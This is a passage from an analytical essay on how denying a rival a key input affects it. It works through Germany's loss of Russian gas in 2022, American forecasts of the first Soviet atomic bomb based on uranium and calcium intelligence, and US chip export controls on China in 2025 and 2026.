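Russia reduced its deliveries in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. The German economy slowed but did not collapse. Bachmann and colleagues estimated the loss by comparing actual GDP with a joint forecast five German institutes had published that spring. Over the four quarters from July 2022, the forecast was 1.9 per cent higher than actual GDP, and the gap had grown to 3 per cent after a year. They treat this as an upper estimate, since other bad news may also have reduced output. But the institutes made their forecast after the invasion, so the comparison leaves out any damage they already expected. Even so, the result is much closer to the March forecast than to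 a loss of 12 per cent.

### Replacement imports

Sceptics can fairly object that Germany coped mostly by importing gas from other countries. Between July 2022 and March 2023, it lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of its usual consumption. Additional imports from elsewhere replaced about 33 percentage points and lower consumption saved 20, while roughly 10 points went into storage. Norway provided almost half of the additional imports.

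By the formula, most of the difference between a mild year and a disastrous one came from the supply response. With a 1 per cent share and an elasticity of 0.1, a 20 per cent cut reduces output by 0.7 per cent. The 41 per cent cut Germany would have faced with no new imports reduces it by 8 per cent.

It also explains much of Krebs's error. Krebs expected new imports to cover 15 per cent of yearly consumption and manufacturers to lose 53 per cent of their gas, or 21 and 33 per cent in the better scenario. Industry actually used 26 per cent less gas. If you put that figure into Krebs's method, the loss before demand effects is roughly 0.6 to 1.5 per cent of GDP, well within Bachmann and colleagues' range. So we can't tell from the mild outcome alone which side was right about substitution.

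Factory output is better evidence. If industry used gas in fixed proportion to output, total industrial production should have fallen by about 26 per cent, as its gas use did, but it hardly fell. Production dropped by close to 20 per cent in the most energy-intensive industries and only slightly in the rest. This contradicts Krebs's fourth step, in which shortages spread from the chemical and metal plants to their customers. Many of those customers bought from abroad instead, and German net imports of plastics, aluminium and tyres rose.

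Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, sorted 157 sentences in which German executives told investors how they were dealing with the gas problem. About 30 per cent concerned other kinds of energy, 25 per cent using less, and 23 per cent other suppliers. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF warned in a newspaper in March 2022 that a cut-off could destroy German prosperity, but a month later the company told investors that it was preparing substitutes for gas.

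Two other explanations for the mild outcome are weaker. The weather accounted for less than 13 per cent of the gas saved in 2022. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could also have managed without the Russian gas it bought in the five months after the proposed embargo date of 1 April, because it imported only about 100 terawatt-hours in that time and still had 160 in storage at the end of the winter.

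Unusually, Germany could share its shortage with its neighbours. Hamilton, in *Discussion of “The Power of Substitution”*, points out that Germany passed much of it on to France, Belgium and Switzerland by sending them less gas. A rival can do this only if it has access to a large market that the denying side doesn't control.

### A single project is harder to adjust

Gas was about 1 per cent of German national spending, while a weapons or AI programme may spend a large part of its budget on the denied input. This makes a big difference even at the same elasticity. Here is the four-year programme again, with half of its supply:

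| Input share | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 10% | 6.2 years | 4.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 7.4 years | 6.0 years | 5.7 years |

At an elasticity of 0.5, losing half the supply delays the programme by two weeks if the input share is 1 per cent and by two years if it is 50 per cent. An AI developer that spends half its budget on compute is in the second case, so the German result is a poor guide to how it would cope.

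The elasticity is probably also lower for a single project than for a whole economy, which has more ways to adjust. Suppose an industry makes 100 units of output. Efficient factories make 50 of them with one unit of gas each, and inefficient factories make the other 50 with three units of gas each. No factory can reduce the gas it needs per unit of output. If the industry loses 50 of its 200 units of gas and every factory takes an equal cut, output falls by 25 per cent. If the efficient factories keep all their gas, the inefficient ones lose a third of their output and the industry's output falls by only 17 per cent.

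This works only if the gas goes where it produces the most. Krebs assumed that a government agency would in effect distribute it at random. Germany instead let the price of gas rise and gave customers a credit based on 80 per cent of their past use. Households still saved the full market price of each extra unit they didn't use, so they had good reason to turn the heating down. A price cap would have weakened that incentive.

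A project with one factory can't shift work to another, and a secret weapons programme can't import the finished weapon the way a German company can import ammonia. But a project can take inputs from the rest of the economy. If a government gives its weapons programme first claim on a scarce metal, the country can lose half its supply while the programme loses none. The forecaster should therefore estimate g for the programme, not for the country.

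Geerolf raises the related difficulty that the answer depends on how finely the forecaster divides the economy. When a country loses 30 per cent of its gas, a town at the end of a pipeline may lose all of its supply, and the formula would then put the town's output at zero. Neither calculation is wrong, but the national one is useful only if the country can get gas, or the goods made with it, to that town.

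### Why elasticities rise with time

Elasticities grow as people have more time to convert equipment or redesign products. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle, after a similar rule in chemistry.

The best evidence on the size of the elasticity of substitution comes from energy prices. The *Appendix to "What if?"* (2022), which accompanied the March forecast, reports averages from a review of about 2,000 estimates by Xavier Labandeira and colleagues. For natural gas, a 10 per cent rise in price reduces use by about 1.8 per cent within a year and 6.8 per cent over longer periods. If other inputs and their prices stay the same, the elasticity of substitution therefore rises from 0.18 to 0.68. For heating oil, it rises from 0.02 to about 0.19.

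If we apply the gas figures to the four-year programme, with a 10 per cent share and half the supply, an elasticity of 0.18 throughout would mean a delay of 14 months, and 0.68 throughout would mean four months. If the elasticity is 0.18 for the first year and 0.68 afterwards, the delay is six months. Forecasters will overestimate the delay if they apply a short-run elasticity to a programme that lasts for years, and underestimate it if they apply a long-run elasticity to an emergency.

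The estimates behind these averages vary widely. Geerolf obtained the data behind the review and found that the median short-run estimate for gas was 0.12, a quarter of the estimates were 0.05 or lower, and a tenth were 0.02 or lower. For a 30 per cent cut, the formula gives a loss of 0.8 per cent of GDP at the average elasticity but 23 per cent at 0.02. Most price changes are also much smaller than those a denial would cause, so even a precise estimate might not apply to a denial.

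When the elasticity is this uncertain, a forecaster should calculate the delay for each plausible value and then average the delays. Averaging the elasticities first underestimates the delay. If 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, the four-year programme will take 6.2 or 4.4 years, an average of 5.3. Using the average elasticity, 0.3, in the formula gives only 4.6 years.

### Checking the implied price and cost share

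Every elasticity implies something about how much the rival would pay for more of the denied input, and this provides a way to test it. In the formula, the price of the denied input relative to other inputs rises by a factor of (g/x)^(−1/σ). Its new share of total cost is s × g^r divided by the whole expression inside the square brackets. For the four-year programme with half its supply, the results are:

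| Elasticity | Implied rise in relative price | Implied share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 98% |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 18% |
| 1 | 2 times | 10% |

The price here is the most the programme's managers would pay for one more unit. An elasticity of 0.1 implies they would pay about a thousand times as much as before. At that price, someone would probably smuggle the input in, recycle scrap or mine a very poor deposit. Unless the forecaster can explain why nobody does, either the assumed elasticity or the estimated supply is too low.

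With an elasticity of zero, the denied input would take 100 per cent of spending, and workers and machines would earn nothing. The *Appendix to “What if?”* calls this nonsensical and uses the same test to choose the lowest believable elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.04, a 10 per cent cut in Germany's oil, gas and coal would raise the price of energy almost tenfold and its share of spending from 4 to 26 per cent, which the appendix describes as "borderline reasonable".

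Geerolf draws the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. A 30 per cent cut in gas at an elasticity of 0.1 multiplies its price by 35, and Geerolf doubts that GDP could then fall by only 2.3 per cent. Many firms would close instead of finding substitutes, and governments would ration gas before letting the price rise that far. Hamilton similarly objects that the calculation holds labour and capital fixed, although recessions leave some of both idle. An implausible price can therefore mean that the formula omits something, so the test rules out extreme elasticities more reliably than it confirms moderate ones.

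In Germany, gas rose from about 1 per cent of national spending to about 4 per cent at its peak. Since the country was using 20 per cent less gas, the price must have risen roughly fivefold, which implies an elasticity of about 0.14. This estimate is rough because it combines a peak price with an average quantity, and many customers were still on older, cheaper contracts. But it is close to the short-run estimates from before the crisis and well above 0.05, the level at which the losses Geerolf describes become severe.

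A government programme's inputs often have no market price, but we can infer one from the programme's behaviour. Suppose its supply of a metal has halved and its managers are recovering more from scrap at 20 times the old price. Another unit must then be worth at least 20 times as much to them as before, so the elasticity of substitution can't be higher than about 0.23.

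## The uranium estimate of 1945 to 1949 and the Soviet response

By the end of 1945 American officials had considered that the Soviet government might mine low-grade uranium ore whatever it cost, but this possibility had little effect on their later forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb.

### How much uranium the Allies controlled

The joint American and British body that bought up foreign uranium was called the Combined Development Trust. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who also ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. In a memorandum of 3 December, Groves (1945) told the US secretary of war how much of the world's uranium the Trust's group of countries controlled. The answer depended on how far ahead one looked and how much one was willing to pay:

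- They controlled 97 per cent of output from the countries already producing uranium.
- Of the large, poorer deposits that companies could soon mine commercially, they controlled 60 per cent, all in South Africa. Sweden had the rest.
- Of the large low-grade deposits that someone might develop in ten years or more "if no consideration is given to costs", they controlled only 35 per cent. The Soviet Union and Argentina had the other 65 per cent.

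In 1945 Groves, who was in charge of denying uranium to the Soviet Union, thought the Soviet deposits were far inferior to the Trust's and probably out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". So he had identified one way around the denial, but he expected it to take much longer than it did. In 1947, Soviet mines in Central Asia processed 176,000 tonnes of very poor ore.

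He also warned that complete control was impossible, and assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. A rival could meet that need with a tiny share of the world's supply. Soviet search teams had already found about 200 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in May and June 1945.

### The forecast dates

The Central Intelligence Group and its successor, the CIA, made the main American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them from the first, in October 1946, to the last, five days before the Soviet test of 29 August 1949.

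| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee forecast in July 1948 that the Soviets would have a bomb by January 1951. It based this mainly on their limited supply of uranium.

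The American forecasts became more precise over time but less accurate, and they continued even after the Soviet test. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test in early September, but analysts who had not heard the news repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the explosion (Burr, 2009).

The analysts had very little direct evidence. Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on atomic energy during the war, and the secret police ran the weapons plants. The CIA's director told Truman in a 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that the agency still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project what it knew into the future.

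The analysts based their earliest dates for a Soviet bomb on the American timeline. The first American reactor started in December 1942, and the first American bomb test took place about 31 months later, in July 1945. In June 1947 the analysts judged that the Soviets had at best reached the American position of December 1942. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". They later moved the limit to mid-1950 because they believed the first Soviet reactor had started in the middle or second half of 1947.

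The most probable date, mid-1953, added three more years. The memorandum to Truman gives no calculation for these extra years. Steury thinks they probably reflect a belief that being cut off from foreign supplies would hurt the Soviet programme.

### Groves's twenty years

Groves himself expected the Soviet Union to take much longer, 20 years, for reasons that had little to do with uranium. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces this forecast to his low opinion of Soviet industry, which American businessmen encouraged. In May 1945 an official of the chemical company DuPont told Groves that workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machinery "pound itself to death".

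Some of the businessmen expected a shorter delay than Groves did. At a meeting on 1 June 1945, DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, estimated that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the one his company had built at Hanford, in Washington state, even if they had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse thought that, with German scientists, they could get a plant that separated uranium with magnets fully working in about three years. The vice-president of Union Carbide expected them to need at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium by passing it as a gas through very fine barriers.

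The Soviets needed only one of these methods, and they chose plutonium. Counting from the meeting, they loaded their first production reactor after three years and tested a bomb after four years and three months, so Carpenter's estimate was close. Groves, by contrast, told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948 that the Soviets would need at least a decade even if America had sent them all its blueprints.

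### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The CIA's analysts had one good source on Soviet uranium that did not depend on geology. Lowenhaupt describes it in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. He was a member of the group that had handled foreign intelligence for the Manhattan Project and then moved to the Central Intelligence Group.

In December 1946 a chemical engineer came forward in Berlin to report that a large chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had just begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day and was sending it east. Lowenhaupt's group knew that the calcium was for making uranium metal, though the engineer believed it slowed something down in the making of atomic explosives. During the war the German company Auergesellschaft had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal, and its chief scientist, Nikolaus Riehl, was now working in the Soviet Union.

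By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the report. The Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled to make it purer. The analysts could find no use outside the atomic programme that explained the order. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of less pure calcium for radio valves. American firms made only three to five tons a year for uses outside the atomic programme. But reactor fuel has to be extremely pure, because traces of elements such as boron absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. Frank Spedding, an American uranium specialist, analysed samples of the Bitterfeld calcium in 1947 and found it good enough for a reactor.

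The analysts also learned that the calcium went to Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. A spy with access to the plant's records supplied the papers for three rail wagons of it that left for the town on 26 July 1947. Adolf Krebs, a German scientist whom the Soviets had taken to Elektrostal for a job interview, had already reported that Riehl was producing uranium in quantity there. British intelligence knew that a ten-ton wagon of uranium ore was going to Elektrostal from Czechoslovakia every ten days, according to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*.

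The analysts could work out from the calcium how much uranium metal the Soviets were preparing to make. Assuming fixed proportions was sound because the reaction uses two atoms of calcium for each atom of uranium. A ton of uranium therefore takes at least a third of a ton of calcium. Thirty tons of raw calcium left about 25 tons after distillation, enough in theory for 74 tons of uranium. The analysts allowed for waste and estimated 50 to 60 tons a month.

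In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, equal to two of the American reactors at Hanford. They set this evidence aside because a project of that size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore available to the Russians". They put those reserves at 2,200 tons of uranium, plus 514 tons of uranium oxide the Soviets already had. They concluded that the programme was going badly and that the Soviets had made too little metal to run more than a very small reactor.

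Lowenhaupt later called this hubris. The analysts never considered that the Soviets might know how much uranium they would have, and that the American figure might be too low.

The analysts' own numbers didn't support their conclusion, at least for the first bomb. In 1949 they assumed that two Hanford-type reactors would need about 200 tons of uranium to start and 500 tons a year to run. The stocks and reserves in the 1947 report, about 2,600 tons in all, would have lasted such a project almost five years. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the analysts expected each ton of reactor fuel to yield 200 to 400 grams. Once a reactor was full and running, 15 to 30 tons of its fuel would therefore have been enough for one bomb. The estimated reserves could limit how many bombs the Soviets built in the 1950s, but they were little help in predicting when the first would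 be ready.

In mid-1949 the calcium and ore evidence still conflicted. By then the Soviets had 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore estimate allowed for probably 850 tons and possibly 1,320. The analysts compromised by assuming one large reactor instead of two.

The calcium evidence showed what the Soviets were planning, but not how much uranium they were actually producing. Their Central Asian mines yielded only about 25 tonnes of uranium metal in 1947, less than two weeks' output for a plant making 60 tonnes a month. Their first production reactor produced 100 megawatts, and they reached a total of 700 or 800 megawatts only in the mid-1950s. The ore estimate was probably closer to actual output in 1947.

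### Vacuum pumps and boron

The United States also tried to deny the Soviets equipment. In April 1946 it put vacuum pumps under export control, which stopped an order that the Soviet trading organisation in New York had just placed. In mid-1947 the analysts learned that the Bitterfeld engineers were short of vacuum pumps and of heat-resistant steel for distilling calcium. The pumps were on order from a firm in the American zone of Germany, and the American army command immediately stopped shipments of both the pumps and the steel to the Soviet zone.

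Lowenhaupt doubts that these controls slowed the Soviet programme much, if at all, though they did force industries in the Soviet bloc to make a wider range of goods. The Soviets were clearly not short of calcium, which supports this doubt. The 680 tons they had in mid-1949 were enough to make about ten times as much uranium as their first production reactor held.

Soviet buyers were also still getting equipment from the United States. Lowenhaupt's group identified about $3 million of goods that a Soviet purchasing team in New York had bought, apparently for the atomic programme. The goods included machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. Yet a CIA report of March 1948 relied heavily on the assumption that the controls were working, and described Soviet atomic plants as held back by a shortage of laboratory equipment.

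That spring, British and American intelligence officers planned to sabotage the calcium by having their agent at Bitterfeld add a little boron-10. This form of boron absorbs neutrons best, so it would ruin the uranium made with the calcium. The Manhattan Project had produced some nearly pure boron-10, and the Americans secretly passed it to the British. Then Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for about a year, probably because the Soviets had opened their own distillation plant. To get enough boron through the remaining steps, the agent would have had to add more of it to the raw calcium, but the agent refused for fear of being caught. The Soviets tested their bomb before anyone could try again, and the boron went back into storage in America.

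### The uranium captured in Germany

When the war in Europe ended in May 1945, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, had only seven tonnes of uranium oxide. According to Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, he had asked for 200 tonnes of pure metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a production reactor. The experimental reactor eventually took 46 tonnes and the production reactor took 150.

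Groves had tried to keep German uranium out of Soviet hands. Auergesellschaft's works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, lay in the future Soviet zone, and on 15 March 1945 American aircraft dropped 1,684 tons of bombs on them. Reconnaissance photographs described in Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence showed that the bombs had destroyed every part of the plant above ground. But a Soviet team still found nearly 100 tonnes of fairly pure uranium oxide there, according to Oleynikov (2000) in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*.

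Two Soviet physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, found a second large stock. Company records in Berlin mentioned several hundred tonnes of uranium, and a manager admitted under interrogation that it was in a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. The physicists searched nine of these without success. In the tenth, Neustadt-Glewe, they found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in a tannery, in barrels next to the barrels of lead used for tanning.

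Historians give different totals for the captured uranium, partly because they count different things. The two large finds came to a little over 200 tonnes of oxide. Kurchatov reported 300 tonnes in 1946, but that figure covered "uranium oxide and other uranium compounds", and so presumably included smaller finds. Uranium oxide is about 85 per cent uranium by weight, so the two large finds held roughly 170 tonnes of uranium, and Kurchatov's 300 tonnes held perhaps 250.

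The two reactors together needed 196 tonnes of uranium. Oleynikov concludes that the captured uranium was enough to start both. Medvedev writes that the production reactor's first load came mostly from captured uranium and from mines in Czechoslovakia and Germany. Both accounts can be true if some of the captured material went to other experiments or was lost in processing. According to Khariton, Kurchatov believed that the uranium found in Germany saved the project a year.

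### New mines and forced labour

The Soviets also began mining in the countries they occupied. They started searching for uranium in Saxony in September 1945 and produced 17.2 tonnes there in 1946, according to the chronology published by Wismut, the company that ran the mines. Wismut had about 200,000 employees in 1950 and 1951. In Czechoslovakia the Soviets took over the output of the old mines at Jáchymov, which had been Germany's main wartime source. Medvedev writes that German prisoners of war and interned German civilians did most of the work in these mines, and that the prisoners of war numbered close to 50,000 in 1948.

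According to a State Department note on the July 1949 forecast, American and British analysts estimated that the Soviets were getting most of their uranium from abroad, chiefly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. They put the total supply at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons came from abroad.

The Soviet Union's own mines were much worse. Before the war, extracting uranium there had cost ten times as much as extracting any other metal, according to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021). In December 1944 Stalin put the secret police, who ran the labour camps, in charge of uranium mining. They combined the Central Asian mines into one enterprise, Combine No. 6, and sent deported Crimean Tatars and prisoners with mining experience to work there. The whole Soviet uranium industry had employed 500 people at the end of 1944. Combine No. 6 had 2,295 prisoners in August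 1945, and by 1950 it had 18,000 workers, including 7,210 prisoners and thousands of deportees. Even after deported Moldavians gained the right to go home, the authorities kept them there because they might talk about the mines.

Medvedev gives these figures for the combine's output. The uranium metal figures for every year except 1947 are estimates, based on the assumption that the mines and plants performed as well as they did in 1947.

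| Year | Ore processed (tonnes) | Concentrate (tonnes) | Uranium metal (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 10,000 | 7 | about 3 |
| 1946 | 35,000 | not given | about 5 |
| 1947 | 176,000 | 66 | about 25 |
| 1948 | not given | about 130 | about 50 |
| 1950 | over 600,000 | not given | about 85 |

The combine produced uranium without regard to the costs of production. In 1947 it recovered about 140 grams of uranium from each tonne of ore. The best ore available to the Americans was at least half uranium, so 50 tonnes of it contained as much uranium as the combine recovered from 176,000 tonnes of its own ore. In the early days, donkeys carried ore from some mines along mountain paths, 75 to 100 kilograms at a time. A tonne of concentrate took about 2,000 tonnes of ore, or at least 20,000 donkey loads.

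### How much the shortage delayed the bomb

The shortage did slow the Soviets down. Stalin's government ordered uranium mining to begin in November 1942, but two years later the effort had produced almost nothing. Mellor finds that a lack of uranium held up the bomb programme in the first years after the war, until supplies arrived from Czechoslovakia and Germany. In 1948 the CIA reported that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress the previous summer.

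With only their own ore, from Central Asia, the Soviets would have had about 83 tonnes of uranium metal by the end of 1948. If output in 1949 was midway between that of 1948 and 1950, they would have had about 150 tonnes by the end of 1949 and reached the 196 tonnes needed for both reactors in mid-1950. They actually loaded the production reactor in the spring and summer of 1948, so by this rough estimate foreign uranium brought the loading forward by about two years.

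Two years is probably too high. The calculation leaves out the Soviet Union's other mines, which produced about a fifth of its ore in 1950. A government with no foreign uranium would also have sent more workers to Central Asia sooner, or it might have built a type of reactor that needs less uranium. Still, the Western powers could have caused a substantial delay if they could have kept the Soviets away from the uranium in Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Soviets already controlled that territory, so the Trust, which could outbid them in the Congo, could do nothing about the mines there.

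Central Asian ore could have supplied at most about 60 tonnes of metal by mid-1948, less than a third of what the two reactors held. Most of the adjustment at first came from finding other supplies, as with Germany's gas in 2022. The low-grade Soviet ore became important later, when the country was building up an arsenal.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

The Soviet test came three years and ten months before the CIA's most probable date of mid-1953, ten months before its earliest date of mid-1950, and four months before the "absolute lower limit" of January 1950. In October 1949 the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months". The committee's chairman then read out the mid-1953 date, and another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Hillenkoetter's defence is hard to accept, because in 1948 he had told Truman that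 a bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible". The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), also written in October 1949, likewise compares the test with the mid-1950 date and omits the 1953 one.

The ten-month error came mostly from a mistake about one reactor. The Soviets started their first reactor on Christmas Day 1946, not in mid- or late 1947 as estimated. In February 1947 they sent Bitterfeld new, more realistic purity requirements, which gave Lowenhaupt's group a clue at the time. But the analysts thought the requirements came from experiments with part of a reactor, when the Soviets already had a working one.

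Adding the American 31 months to the true Soviet starting date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test. Some of that accuracy was luck, because the Soviets had weaker industry than the Americans but also had stolen American designs and knew that a bomb could work. Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable, but it was a much better guide than the analysts' estimate, which added three years to the American timetable.

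It is less clear how much of those three years came from the uranium estimates. After the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained that the agency had relied on estimates of Soviet ore "predicated entirely on geologic reasoning" from pre-war data. However, when the CIA decided in July 1948 that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought, it raised its estimate of the number of bombs but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date. The date should have changed if the CIA had derived it directly from its estimate of the reserves.

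The ore estimates seem to have misled the analysts by making other evidence look unimportant. They led the analysts to discount the calcium. According to Steury, the analysts also believed that the lack of rich ore cancelled out anything the Soviets had gained from German scientists or spying. That would be true if uranium were a hard limit on the programme, because better designs can't help a country with no uranium for its reactors, but the analysts themselves believed that the Soviets had hundreds of tons of uranium oxide.

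The reserve estimates were far too low. In July 1949 the analysts expected the Soviets to exhaust the Saxon deposits in about a year and to have a total of about 2,500 tons of uranium metal by 1957. Wismut's East German mines went on producing until 1990, and in 1967 alone they produced 7,110 tonnes. The error greatly affected forecasts of the Soviet arsenal but had much less effect on forecasts of the first bomb, because the same analysts thought the Soviets had already accumulated at least 1,325 tons of oxide, several times what their first two reactors needed.

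Spying probably saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr, but until at least 1950 CIA analysts believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. We can't simply add that year or two to the year that Kurchatov said German uranium saved, because a bomb design can't be used without plutonium. If a lack of uranium delayed the reactor, some of the time saved on the design would not have made the bomb ready any sooner.

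The analysts also underestimated how many ways the Soviets could make do with less uranium. Kurchatov chose to build a plutonium bomb first partly because it seemed to make better use of scarce uranium. A reactor reduced the uranium-235 in its fuel only from 0.71 to 0.69 per cent, so the Soviets recovered the uranium and used it again in an enrichment plant, although it was radioactive and more dangerous to handle.

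By 1949 the analysts had found another apparent bottleneck. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually heavy water or very pure graphite. The State Department note called heavy water the "absolutely limiting factor" and put the earliest possible bomb at mid-1951 if the Soviets relied on it alone. The analysts had good evidence of a large heavy-water programme and had heard no rumour of suitable graphite, but they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because they could not rule out a graphite reactor. The Soviets had chosen graphite, and Kurchatov told Stalin in 1946 that the reason was speed, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Lowenhaupt later found it odd that nobody had inferred the choice of graphite from the calcium, which was much purer than a heavy-water reactor required.

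Five days before the test, the CIA reported that the Soviets were developing "various means" of using low-grade ore, but that it could not estimate on what scale. The United States was developing such methods too. In December 1949 the general manager of its Atomic Energy Commission said the country now had an assured supply of uranium, partly because it had learned to process low-grade ore from Colorado. America had previously depended on the Belgian Congo because the Colorado ore was so expensive to process, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects*.

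## Chips: making do with older machines, weaker chips and other suppliers

The Western powers tried to keep the Soviet Union short of one material, uranium, whereas the United States and its allies have denied China products at almost every stage of chipmaking. Chinese companies have therefore needed several replacements at once, each with its own drawbacks.

### What the controls cover

The oldest restriction keeps ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China. David Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports the controls, dates American work with the Netherlands on this restriction to 2019 (Feith 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). The United States added controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022 and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024. In April 2025 it also blocked the H20, a weaker chip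 that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers.

The government then eased its limits on finished chips. It allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, and in December it agreed to exports of the H200, a much stronger chip that predates Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

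The rules became stricter for chips outside China. On 16 November 2026 the bureau announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sellers will also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on.

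### Three forecasts and their results

Huawei, best known for phones and network equipment, is also China's leading designer of AI chips. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend AI chips that year "will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Huawei shipped about 812,000, four times as many, according to market research data in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

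Kessler may have meant only the chips Huawei could make without foreign parts. Two months later, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) described the 200,000 as the number Huawei could manufacture "indigenously". Many of the 812,000 chips contained foreign memory and foreign processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. On that reading, the estimate could be right but would be little use for forecasting a delay, because Chinese developers can train models just as well on a chip with Korean memory as on one with Chinese memory. Kessler also warned against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

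That September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They thought the limit would instead be HBM, because the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC would soon be able to make more than enough dies. They expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and then depend on CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, which would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's best chip at the time, the 910C, which takes eight stacks. Without more foreign HBM, they wrote, Huawei "will not be able to fabricate even 1 million" Ascends in 2026.

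Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, which matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks the memory comes from. The last two columns are calculated from each chip's specifications. Bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory.

| Source of memory | Chips | Share of compute | Share of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 | 43% | 31% |
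| HBM stockpiled or smuggled before 2026 | 430,000 | 39% | 36% |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 14% | 25% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 5% | 8% |

Patel and colleagues were almost exactly right about Chinese HBM. Their claim about a million chips is also right, but only barely, because Huawei would have 990,000 without any foreign HBM. But their calculation gave 300,000 at most. They dismissed slower memory as "not suitable for the leading language models", and Huawei then used it in half of its chips. They also predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI expects almost twice as many, and only about 230,000 of them depend on smuggled memory.

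Even the figure for Chinese HBM is in doubt. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming its source.

Epoch AI also calculates that Nvidia will produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM. The ratio is about 25 when all of Huawei's memory is included. Using the larger ratio to forecast Huawei's output would be a single-chokepoint estimate, but Epoch AI does not use it that way.

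In April 2025, the market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported a newspaper's view that SMIC's newest process, N+3, relied on repeated exposures in older lithography machines, "making it hard to match U.S. AI chips on cost". SMIC now mass-produces chips with N+3, and Huawei uses it for the Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026. This cost forecast has held up. If the stronger version of the 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much compute per dollar. The forecast did better than the other two because it predicted a higher cost instead of a maximum output.

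### Older machines and repeated exposures

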